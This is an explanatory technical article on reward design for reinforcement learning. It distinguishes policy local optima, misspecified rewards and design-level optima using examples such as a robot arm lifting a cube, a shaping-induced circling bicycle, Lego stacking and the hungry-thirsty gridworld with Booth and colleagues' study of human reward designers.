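# Local optima in hand-designed reward functions and automated reward search

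## Reward functions, reward shaping and the meanings of "local optimum"

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Roboticists use it, mostly in simulation, to train walking robots, robot hands and racing drones. The numbers come from a reward function, often a few lines of code, which engineers usually design by writing a version, training a robot on it, watching what the robot does and revising it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave this job to a language model in *Eureka*, and many others have since done the same. When progress stops, whether a person or a machine is designing the reward, people often say that something is "stuck in a local optimum". The phrase covers several different failures, and each needs a different remedy.

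### A robot arm and a cube

Take a robot arm at a table with a cube on it. Its task is to lift the cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. Some twenty times a second the arm's program reads an observation, such as the joint angles and the position of the cube, and outputs an action, a command to the motors. The policy is the rule that maps the one to the other. In current work it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. One attempt at the task is an episode. At each step *t* of the episode the reward function gives a number $r_t$, and the return is their sum:

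$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ is at most 1; a value below 1 makes early reward count for more than late reward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The simplest reward for the cube is a sparse one, which gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. In *Support2Sim* (2026), the sparse reward is 1 only if the task is complete at the last step of the episode. Such a reward is easy to write but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never grips a cube and carries it to a mark. Nearly every attempt therefore scores zero, however close it came. *Support2Sim* starts 15% of its training episodes with the hand above the grasp point, 15% with the object already in the grip and 10% with the hand holding it over the goal, so that even a poor policy can succeed.

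A shaped, or dense, reward adds terms that give credit for partial progress. robosuite, a library of simulated robot tasks, includes one for lifting a cube. Before rescaling, it gives between 0 and 1 at each step for bringing the arm to the cube, another 0.25 for grasping it and another 1 for lifting it. In SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, the reaching term is 1 − tanh(10*d*), where *d* is the distance in metres between the hand and the cube. The term is about 0.005 at 30 cm, 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.90 at 1 cm, so small movements towards the cube raise the reward before the arm touches anything.

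These formulas are short by current standards. The cube-lifting reward in *FOCUS* (2026) has six main terms, with weights of 10, 8, 15, 5, 16 and 10. The terms also contain constants for heights, distances and the steepness of curves. Ten values for each weight would give a million combinations, and testing each one requires training a policy.

The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions more likely. It limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) credits this one algorithm with the successes in locomotion, manipulation and drone racing, and observes that most practitioners leave the algorithm unchanged and work instead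 on the reward and the rest of the training environment.

### The reward design problem

An engineer does not care about the return for its own sake. What matters is whether the cube ends up at the mark, and the measure of that is the fitness function, *F*. If a trained arm completes the hold in eight of ten test episodes, its fitness is 0.8. The separation of reward from fitness goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated designers, writes the resulting problem as

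$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. *R* is one reward function. *M* is the environment, which consists of the arm, the table, the cube and their physics. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure running in that environment, for example PPO with particular settings, and $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy it produces when trained on *R*. *F* scores that policy. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training, which starts from random parameters and explores at random. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration, and $R^*$ is a member of it with the highest average fitness. Some papers, including *MLREF* (2026), omit the expectation, but it matters when results vary widely between runs. If a reward produces a policy that always lifts the cube in half of all runs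 and one that never does in the other half, its expected fitness is 0.5, even though its best runs score 1.

The formula contains two nested searches. The learner searches over policies while the reward stays fixed, and the designer searches over rewards, evaluating each one only after the learner has finished training on it. On the cube, one round of the designer's search might consist of ten candidate rewards, each with a million simulation steps of training. A whole search of five such rounds would use 50 million steps for policy training.

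Park and colleagues write the same nesting as a bi-level optimisation, with one maximisation as a constraint on another. Their inner search returns the best policy for the training environment, whereas $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is whatever policy the training procedure produces. Shaping exists because these two policies can differ. If training always found the best policy, the sparse reward would be good enough for the cube, because a policy that maximises it succeeds as often as any policy can. Engineers add reaching and grasping terms because real learners fail to find that policy in the time available.

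Whether a reward is good or bad therefore depends on the learning context, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the environment. *MLREF* states that the choice of reward "entirely determines the behavior that is learned", but this holds only while that context stays the same. Ma and colleagues point out that one reward may perform very differently under the same algorithm when the settings change.

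### Three failures with one name

In *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes moving a lifting task from one robot to another. The original arm had learned the task, while the new one "could only go close but not pick up". The user had also changed the object's placement and removed a reward term. Robot arms often hover beside the object in this way, and the behavior alone does not reveal the cause. Calling it a "local optimum" does not help much either. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022), on a robot arm that stacks boxes, warns of "a local optimum introduced accidentally through the reward shaping". This could mean that the reward's best policy is wrong, or that the learner never reaches the best policy.

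**A local optimum of the policy** is a behaviour that no small change would improve, although a better behaviour exists under the same fixed reward. Suppose the arm trains on robosuite's shaped reward, in episodes of 1,000 steps with no discounting. If it holds its open gripper around the cube, it collects nearly 1 per step, or about 1,000 in all. It could collect about 2,150 by lifting the cube at step 100 and keeping it up. But small changes towards lifting may lower the reward, because a gripper that closes a little, or unevenly, pushes the cube away and reduces the reaching term. PPO changes the policy in small steps and learns from its own recent attempts, so it can converge on holding the open gripper around the cube.

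For tasks with a goal position, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, define a local optimum more precisely. They call it stable if it has a basin of attraction, a surrounding region of policies from which further training always leads back to it. The reward they study is highest at the goal, so the local optima are policies that get stuck before reaching it. A sparse reward can cause a similar problem by creating a plateau, where hovering and every small variation on it score zero.

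**A misspecified reward** is one whose best policy is not the behaviour the designer wanted. If robosuite's reward kept its values but the episode ended as soon as the arm lifted the cube, an arm that lifted at step 100 would collect at most 126, from 99 steps at 1.25 and one at 2.25. An arm that gripped the cube and never lifted it could collect close to 1,250. Lifting would still have the highest reward of any single step, but training maximises the sum, so better learning would only make the arm wait more reliably. robosuite's own episodes run for a fixed number of steps, so its reward does not have this fault. The cube-lifting code in *Text2Reward* (2023), which a language model wrote, gives 5 for a completed lift and at most 3 for all the partial terms together. That margin is comfortable at any one step, but under the early-ending rule two steps of near-success would be worth more than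 the completed lift.

**A local optimum of the design**, one level up, is a reward function whose fitness does not improve with any edit the designer would try, although a better reward function exists. Suppose an arm lifts the cube in 40% of its attempts. Raising the weight on lifting lowers the success rate, as does stiffening the penalty on jerky motion or making any other single change on the designer's list. The designer keeps the reward, although making two of those changes together would have raised the success rate to 80%. This can happen even if the learner finds the best policy for every reward the designer tries.

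A scripted lift is the quickest way to separate the first two cases. The engineer programs the arm to pick up the cube, runs it in the simulator and adds up its return under the same reward. If the scripted lift earns a higher return than the trained policy, the reward ranks the two behaviours correctly and the fault lies in the training. Training for longer then shows whether the learner was merely slow, and starting with the cube already gripped shows whether it can learn to lift once past the difficult part. If the scripted lift earns a lower return, the reward is more likely to be misspecified, but a clumsy script is weak evidence because a smoother lift might have scored higher.

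The test also works in reverse, with a script for an unwanted behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for a simulated humanoid whose benchmark comes with hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two of the paper's authors, acting as human raters, judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned comparable reward, so the fault lies in the reward rather than in the training.

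To show a local optimum of the design, someone has to train policies under each edited reward several times and find that no edit raises the average fitness. Scripts cannot show this. Someone must also find a better reward that works in the same learning context, because otherwise the designer may already have the best reward there is. The better reward is the hard part to find by hand, but a wide automated search can find one.

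### Getting stuck with two weights

Whether a design is stuck depends on which edits count as available. A small example with made-up numbers shows how. Let the reward for the cube be

$$R = \text{reach} + a \cdot \text{lift} - b \cdot \text{jerk}$$

where *a* sets the credit for raising the cube and *b* the penalty for abrupt motion. The reaching term keeps a weight of 1, because multiplying all the weights by one positive number scales every return alike and leaves the best policy as it was; only the ratios count. The table gives the fitness, as the share of successful holds, after training under each pair of weights.

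| Lift weight | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| *a* = 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| *a* = 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| *a* = 8 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

A designer starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, with a fitness of 0.25, and can only double or halve one weight at a time. Doubling *a* raises the fitness to 0.40, but no single edit improves it further. Doubling *a* again lowers it to 0.20, because the arm grabs at the cube and drops it. Doubling *b* instead lowers it to 0.30, because the penalty discourages lifting. Larger changes to one weight don't help either, as the rest of that row and column show.

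If the designer can double both weights together, the fitness rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and a second doubling raises it to 0.80. Doubling keeps the balance between lifting and smoothness the same but shrinks the reward for hovering near the cube relative to both. The table and the learner are unchanged, but the reward with a fitness of 0.40 is no longer a local optimum because the set of permitted edits has changed.

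A different starting point would also have worked. A designer who changes one weight at a time and always takes the best neighbouring cell reaches 0.80 from ten of the twelve cells, and gets stuck only when starting from the two at the top left. This is a reason to restart a search from several places, as Ma and colleagues do. They also allow more kinds of edit than the table can show. Their language model can change a constant, rewrite the form of a term or add a new term. Allowing a wider range of edits removes local optima, and if any reward could be reached from any other in one edit, none would remain. The designer would then have to search the whole space, limited by the number of policies there is money to train.

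The success rates in a real table are also noisy. With ten test episodes, a success rate of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.15, and random variation between training runs adds more, so a designer cannot tell 0.40 from 0.50. Some designs may look stuck only because of this noise.

Any comparison of hand-written rewards with automated search raises three questions. The first is whether hand designs get stuck, meaning that better rewards exist for the same learning context and fitness function but the designers' usual edits would have missed them. The second is what gets a search unstuck, since larger edits, more starting points, keeping several candidates at once and a bigger training budget could each account for an improvement. The third is whether the human baseline is fair. It is often the reference reward, the hand-written function that ships with a benchmark. Its author may have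 trained far fewer policies than the search did, or may have been aiming at something other than the score used to compare them.

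## Shaped rewards that trap the learner

Guiding terms help a learner that would otherwise find no reward, but they can also teach it something other than the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a target 1,000 metres away. In their account of the first attempts, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

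Suppose, for simplicity, that the bicycle earns one point for every metre it moves closer to the target and loses nothing for moving away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres brings it about 100 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it 100 metres back on the other, so each lap earns about 100 points for no net progress. If the target is 1,000 metres away, riding straight to it earns 1,000 points once. The circling bicycle earns about as much in ten laps and can keep going.

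### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a class of guiding terms that cannot cause this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called the potential, to every state *s* of the environment. When an action takes the agent from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added term is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

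Klassen, whose lecture slides present their paper, works through a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions lie in a row with the goal at the end. Each move between positions earns −1, the last move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to every forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. The learner can repeat this without limit and eventually earn more than the 106 points it would get by riding straight to the goal, which ends the episode.

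If the four positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, a forward move still earns 2, but a backward move costs 4 because the agent loses the 3 it gained going forward. Going forward and back therefore costs 2, as it did before shaping. Over a longer loop, from the position with potential 3 to the one with potential 9 and back, shaping adds 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0. Shaping adds 9 points in total to every route from the first position to the goal, however long, so the best route stays the same.

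With discounting, the added terms along a path of *T* steps sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At γ = 0.9, going from potential 3 to 6 adds 2.4, and going back adds −3.3, which discounting reduces to −2.97. The loop loses 0.57 rather than breaking even. This does not favour any policy, since over an unlimited run the last potential shrinks to nothing and every path ends up with the same total, −Φ(*s*₀). Robot training usually stops episodes at a time limit, however, and then the term γ^*T*Φ(*s_T*) remains as a small bonus for finishing in a state of high potential.

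The proof uses the optimal Q-value, *Q\**(*s*, *a*), which is the highest expected return available after taking action *a* in state *s*. Adding the shaping term changes it to *Q\**(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Because Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in a given state, the best action there remains the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

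No potential function could have produced the bicycle's reward. If Φ rises by 100 on the half of the lap that approaches the target, it must fall by 100 on the other half, but Randløv and Alstrøm's reward did not penalize riding away from the target. If the potential had been the negative of the distance to the target, a lap would have added nothing to the total reward.

The bicycle's reward is usually read as misspecified, which is probably right if the ride is long and distant reward isn't discounted much. Under the one-point-per-metre version, a straight ride earns a point for every metre travelled, whereas a circle earns only 1/π, or about 0.32. If the discount factor makes distant reward nearly worthless, the straight ride is still the best policy, and circling is a local optimum that the faulty term makes attractive. The quoted account confirms that the reward function rewarded circling,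 but not that it rewarded circling more than a straight ride.

### A goal behind a wall

Trott and colleagues studied a basic shaped reward for goal-reaching tasks. The learner receives it at the end of the episode, and it equals 1 at the goal and minus the remaining distance anywhere else. The reward is not misspecified, since the goal scores highest, but it can still trap a learner, as a small made-up grid shows. The numbers in the grid are distances to the goal, counted in moves as though there were no walls.

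| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle | 6 | wall | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom | 5 | 4 (start) | 3 | wall | 1 | 0 (goal) |

The agent has twelve moves per episode and at first chooses them at random. Most episodes finish in or just outside the dead end at the bottom left. An episode scores −3 if it finishes against the wall in column 3, −4 if it finishes at the start, and −7 if it reaches the top left corner. Training makes the moves that led to better scores more likely, in this case moves to the right, so nearly every episode soon ends against the wall.

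The agent's policy has reached a local optimum. One step back from the wall lowers the score to −4. To beat −3, the agent has to move left from the start, then up twice, right four times, and once more either right or down. An agent choosing every move at random would begin an episode this way about once in 33,000 attempts, and training has by now made moves to the left even rarer.

A potential based on distance does not help. With Φ equal to minus the distance, the step to the wall adds 1 and each of the first three steps of the way round subtracts 1. The theorem guarantees that the way round is still the best policy, but not that a learner will find it in a finite amount of training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from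 the potential. The potential therefore works like a first guess about how good each state is. On the grid this guess is wrong, because the dead end has a higher potential than the top left corner, and the learner needs enough experience to correct it.

A better guess for Φ would remove the trap. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if Φ equals the true optimal value of each state. On the grid, a designer could use minus the number of moves remaining on the real route (11 at the wall, 7 in the top left corner), and each step along it would add 1. But this requires a map of the walls, and a designer who could write down such values for a walking robot would have little need for reinforcement learning.

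*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary and potential-based reward shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind made training converge only marginally faster. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale. This matters more for the search over reward designs than for the learner, because setting a weight somewhat too high or too low does less harm.

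Trott and colleagues change the reward instead. Suppose the designer knows where the agent gets stuck. Calling that place the anti-goal, *ḡ*, and the goal *g*, they replace the reward for every unsuccessful end position with

$$r' = \min\big[0,\; -d(s, g) + d(s, \bar g)\big]$$

where *d* is distance. On the grid the anti-goal is the cell against the wall, and ending there still scores −3. The top left corner, four moves away from it, now scores −7 + 4 = −3 too, as does every cell on the way there. Nothing pulls the agent back to the wall any more, although nothing pulls it round the wall either until it reaches column 4 of the top row, where the score rises to −1. Beyond that column the score is 0, and at the goal it is 1.

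In most tasks nobody knows the anti-goal in advance, and a fixed one might create a new trap elsewhere. Sibling Rivalry, a method from Trott and colleagues, estimates it from the agent's behaviour. It runs two episodes from the same start towards the same goal, and each uses the other's end position as its anti-goal. The episode that ended closer to the goal shows where the policy is converging, so the method leaves it out of the update unless it reached the goal or ended within a set distance ε of the other. If one episode reaches the goal, the distances to the goal and anti-goal cancel in the other's reward, so failure scores 0. As the policy improves, the reward therefore becomes the sparse reward, and the shaping causes no lasting distortion.

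Trott and colleagues tested their method mainly in a two-dimensional maze and a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged "ant". They compared it with the plain distance reward and with two techniques for sparse rewards. One adds a curiosity bonus for surprising outcomes, and the other, hindsight replay, relabels a failed episode as a success at reaching wherever it ended. The table shows how many of five runs found the goal.

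| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |
| Curiosity | 1 | 2 |
| Hindsight replay | 1 | 3, none with a high success rate |

Five runs is a small sample, but zero against five in both mazes is hard to attribute to chance. However, the method requires tuning ε. When ε was too large in the point maze, the agent went back to the corridor that had trapped it under the plain distance reward, and when it was too small, the agent explored too much and progressed slowly. In the longest U-shaped corridor, only a narrow range of values worked. The method also needs a task with a definable goal position and control over each episode's start and goal, so it is not clear that it would help a robot learn to walk smoothly.

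Another of their tasks has no wall. The agent moves over a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all off at the start, and must switch some on to copy a picture. If the picture has 20 lit pixels, a random switch is wrong 149 times out of 169, so the agent soon learns never to switch any and makes no further progress. In Minecraft, where the agent had to build a given structure, it stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes. Neither task forces the agent to move away from the goal before reaching it. The agent gets trapped only because, before it is trained, it makes so many mistakes that doing nothing scores better.

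### Stacking bricks

Robot manipulation combines several of these problems. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to complete the task. They trained ten agents in each condition using DDPG, an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly.

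Popov and colleagues' agents learned nothing from a sparse reward of 1 for each step in which the bricks were stacked. When the researchers added a reward of 0.25 for holding a brick off the table, the agents learned to grasp it, but very slowly. A further reward of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick helped them learn to grasp much faster, but they never went on to stack the bricks.

An agent that held the brick for the entire episode would earn 37.5, whereas agents that reliably stacked the bricks earned over 100. The reward correctly ranks stacking above holding, so holding is only a local optimum of the policy. It resembles a plateau, because carrying the brick towards its place doesn't change the reward until the bricks join, and the arm may drop the brick on the way. Popov and colleagues added a term that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches the stacking position,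 and the agents then solved the full task.

The three simpler rewards all score about zero on stacking, which is the fitness here. A designer who looked only at that score would have no sign that the extra terms were helping and might stop one edit too early. The only evidence of progress was the grasping, which the fitness function doesn't measure. This is a plateau in the search over designs, not a true local optimum, because one more edit raised the fitness.

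Popov and colleagues also describe three accidents from earlier versions of the reward:

- **The agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.** To do better, it would have had to let go and grip the brick again, losing reward in the meantime. This is a local optimum of the policy.
- **The agent refused to stack because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.** If the weights resembled the final ones, a gap of ten steps would cost 2.5 points, and four steps with the bricks stacked would win that back. Stacking would remain the better policy except near the end of the episode, so this too is a local optimum of the policy.
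- **The agent flipped the brick over, because the code for the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick.** As a reward for grasping alone, this is misspecified. Within the full reward, a finished stack would presumably still earn more than a flipped brick, and the error would then create another local optimum of the policy.

Only the flipped brick involves a plain mistake in the code. The other two come from terms that each look reasonable alone.

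### Remedies outside the reward

Popov and colleagues also got past the plateau without adding a reward term. When some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper, a few agents learned the full task with only the grasping and stacking rewards, but these starts were not enough with the sparse reward. When episodes instead started at random points along the path of an arm that could already do the task, all the agents learned to stack within a million steps using only the sparse reward. With the shaped reward and ordinary starts, learning took up to ten million steps. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the million steps do not include training the controller that supplied the starting points, though a human demonstrator could supply them instead.

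A stronger learner can also help, because a reward that looks hopeless with one learner may be adequate for another. In a simpler version of the task, with a sparse reward and the brick already in the gripper, Popov and colleagues varied only how often DDPG updated its networks. With one update per simulation step, it had made no visible progress after a million steps, but with 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000. Similarly, on the bicycle task, Randløv and Alstrøm had used one network to balance and another to steer. Some twenty years later, Le and Chung used a newer algorithm to train a single network to do both without shaping.

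Other parts of the training environment can matter more than the reward. Park and colleagues took benchmark tasks that worked and removed one design choice at a time. A simulated humanoid scored 7,554 with the original design and 5,237 after they replaced its shaped reward with a sparse one. When they kept the shaped reward but no longer ended episodes early on failure, it scored only 705. With a single starting position instead of varied ones, it scored 5,735. On a task with a robot hand, each of these three changes reduced the score to zero. But early endings and varied starts don't always help. Removing either one slightly improved the result for ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

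Varied terrain can also remove some local optima that a designer would otherwise have to penalise one by one, because an odd gait that works on flat ground may fail at the first hurdle. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues trained simulated bodies over many kinds of obstacle with a simple reward for forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump and crouch, although the reward had no terms for these movements. Variety works by making the task harder, so designers often combine it with a curriculum that starts on easy ground and adds difficulty as the policy improves.

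Designers can also phase in penalties during training, which keeps the form of the reward but changes its weights over time. Suppose a success earns 100 points and an untrained arm succeeds once in 200 attempts, so an average attempt earns 0.5 points. If the penalty for jerky motion subtracts 2 points per attempt, the arm does better by keeping still, like the agent that stopped placing blocks. A tenth of that penalty subtracts only 0.2 points, so trying is still worthwhile. Once the arm succeeds most of the time, the designer can raise the penalty to its full size without making the arm stop trying. The designer also has to tune the schedule, and the arm may stop again if the penalty rises too early.

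Shaping can even change the body or the physics. Randløv returned to shaping with this approach in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000). *Shaping in Practice* (2018) applied a similar idea to a real robot leg learning to hop, using "training wheels", temporary hardware changes that make learning easier.

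## The hungry-thirsty gridworld: exhaustive search and thirty human experts

Training a robot on every reward its designer might have written is impractical, so robot experiments rarely show how far a hand-written reward falls short of the best one. In a small enough simulated world, a computer can try thousands of rewards and rank them. Singh and colleagues did this in 2009, and another group later watched people design rewards by hand for nearly the same world.

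The world is a 6 × 6 grid with some internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it stops hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, which then returns with 10% probability at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back.

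The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers, [*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*], define it.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | *a* | *b* |
| Not hungry | *c* | *d* |

The fitness function, written as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. As with the weights in the cube example, multiplying all four numbers by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, and neither does adding the same amount to each. For example, the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] ranks all policies exactly as the fitness function does.

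### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Each agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each situation and corrects an entry after every step. An agent lived for 75,000 steps, and its fitness counted from the first step, so it included the mistakes made while learning. Running one lifetime for each reward function takes 243 million steps. The full search took many more, because they averaged over sampled food and water positions and tried several learning rates and exploration settings for each reward function, keeping the best.

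The best reward function was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. Unlike the fitness function, it depends on whether the agent is thirsty, and a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had this kind of extra penalty. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but it ate less.

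The fitness function falls short only because the agent has 75,000 steps and must spend some of them discovering the best policy. The thirst penalty speeds up this learning. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the agent gets no reward for drinking, so it can learn that water is useful only after it has eaten. Q-learning then passes that information back along the path roughly one step per visit. Food and water can be 16 steps apart, and thirst returns before the end of more than four in five walks of that length. With the penalty, drinking raises the agent's reward immediately.

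Singh and colleagues also found that the best reward of the form [0, 0, *x*, *x*] did very poorly, while thirst-blind rewards with two freely chosen values did better. Both kinds rank policies in the same order, so the difference must come from how the agent learns. The researchers attribute it to the agent's initial estimates, which are all close to zero. If each hungry step gives a reward of −0.05, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it has not, so it keeps exploring. A reward of zero for hunger gives it no such reason to explore.

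Singh, Lewis and colleagues make this dependence on the learner explicit in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by defining the agent to include its learning algorithm, its representation of the world and all its parameters. However, the search provides little evidence about local optima in reward design. An exhaustive search cannot get stuck in one, and the published results do not show whether someone adjusting one number at a time would have reached the same optimum.

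### Rewards fitted to one learning context

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at companies and universities who had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error, a figure that Ma and colleagues cite to motivate Eureka. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward. Most judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and 15 also plotted a performance measure. Thirteen said they had changed the reward because the agent's behaviour had plateaued at an unsatisfactory level, and seven had changed it to close a loophole that the agent was exploiting. These answers show that practitioners often see agents plateau in training, but not whether revising the reward stopped helping.

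Designing by trial and error means testing each reward with one algorithm and one group of settings, and the result may not suit any other. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. Let $\bar F_D(r)$ be the average fitness of policies trained on reward *r* across a collection *D* of learning contexts, and let $D_1$ be the one or few contexts in which the designer worked. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ exists for which

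$$\bar F_{D_1}(r_1) > \bar F_{D_1}(r_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \bar F_{D}(r_1) < \bar F_{D}(r_2)$$

In other words, $r_1$ wins where the designer tested it and loses more widely.

To find out how common this is, the team trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards while varying the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, with ten runs each. They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network methods, PPO, DDQN and A2C, on 107 rewards written by people. They ranked the rewards by fitness in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half.

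| Contexts compared | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

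At τ = 0.11, if there are no ties, the rankings under two learning rates put the same reward ahead in about 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even for PPO and A2C, the most similar algorithms, the figure is only about 62%.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Ten runs give a rough average, and the paper does not report how well two batches of ten runs agree in the same context. One retest suggests that the noise is large. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The score is the number of steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes of 200 steps. With 30 new runs each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still wide but about half its original size, as expected after picking the most extreme of 107 cases.

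Noise also weakens the claim that each context has its own best reward. The winner at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the rescaled fitness function. When Booth and colleagues retrained the winners 1,000 times each, this reward averaged about 107,000 at γ = 0.8, against 88,000 for the reward that had ranked first there, and it roughly matched the winner at γ = 0.5. It did clearly worse at the higher learning rate, with 54,000 against 77,000. Overfitting therefore does occur, but this simple reward transferred better than the rankings suggest.

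In the same retests at γ = 0.99, changing *b* from −0.05 to 0 lowered the average from about 98,000 to 85,000, even though it created a thirst penalty of 0.05, close to the best value in the 2009 search. These agents trained for 400,000 steps, more than five times as long as the earlier ones lived. The longer training probably made the penalty's guidance unnecessary and left only the distortion.

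### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people from four American universities to design a reward for the gridworld. The group consisted of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. An "expert" here is therefore someone trained in reinforcement learning, who need not have years of experience tuning robots.

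Each session lasted an hour. Participants chose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, then trained agents, talking aloud as they worked. The screen showed the true fitness during training, the return under the participant's own reward and a map of where the agent spent its time. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination, with a bonus of $10 for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants used the 6 × 6 grid, but they struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

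Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. That reward was the best for both PPO and A2C among the 107 hand-written rewards in the algorithm comparison.

To test whether a submitted reward described the task correctly, the researchers computed its best policy by value iteration, using the participant's discount factor. The test therefore didn't depend on whether a learner would have found that policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, were misspecified for at least one layout.

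The transcripts suggest this happened because most participants (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each situation was in itself. Participant P25 reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and that being both is worst, and so chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. This is a sensible ranking of situations, but an agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, and it can drink at every step without ever going near the food.

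Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4 × 4 grid, and that constant drinking keeps thirst away. An agent that stays at the water and never eats earns 0.3 per step, or 60 points in a 200-step episode.

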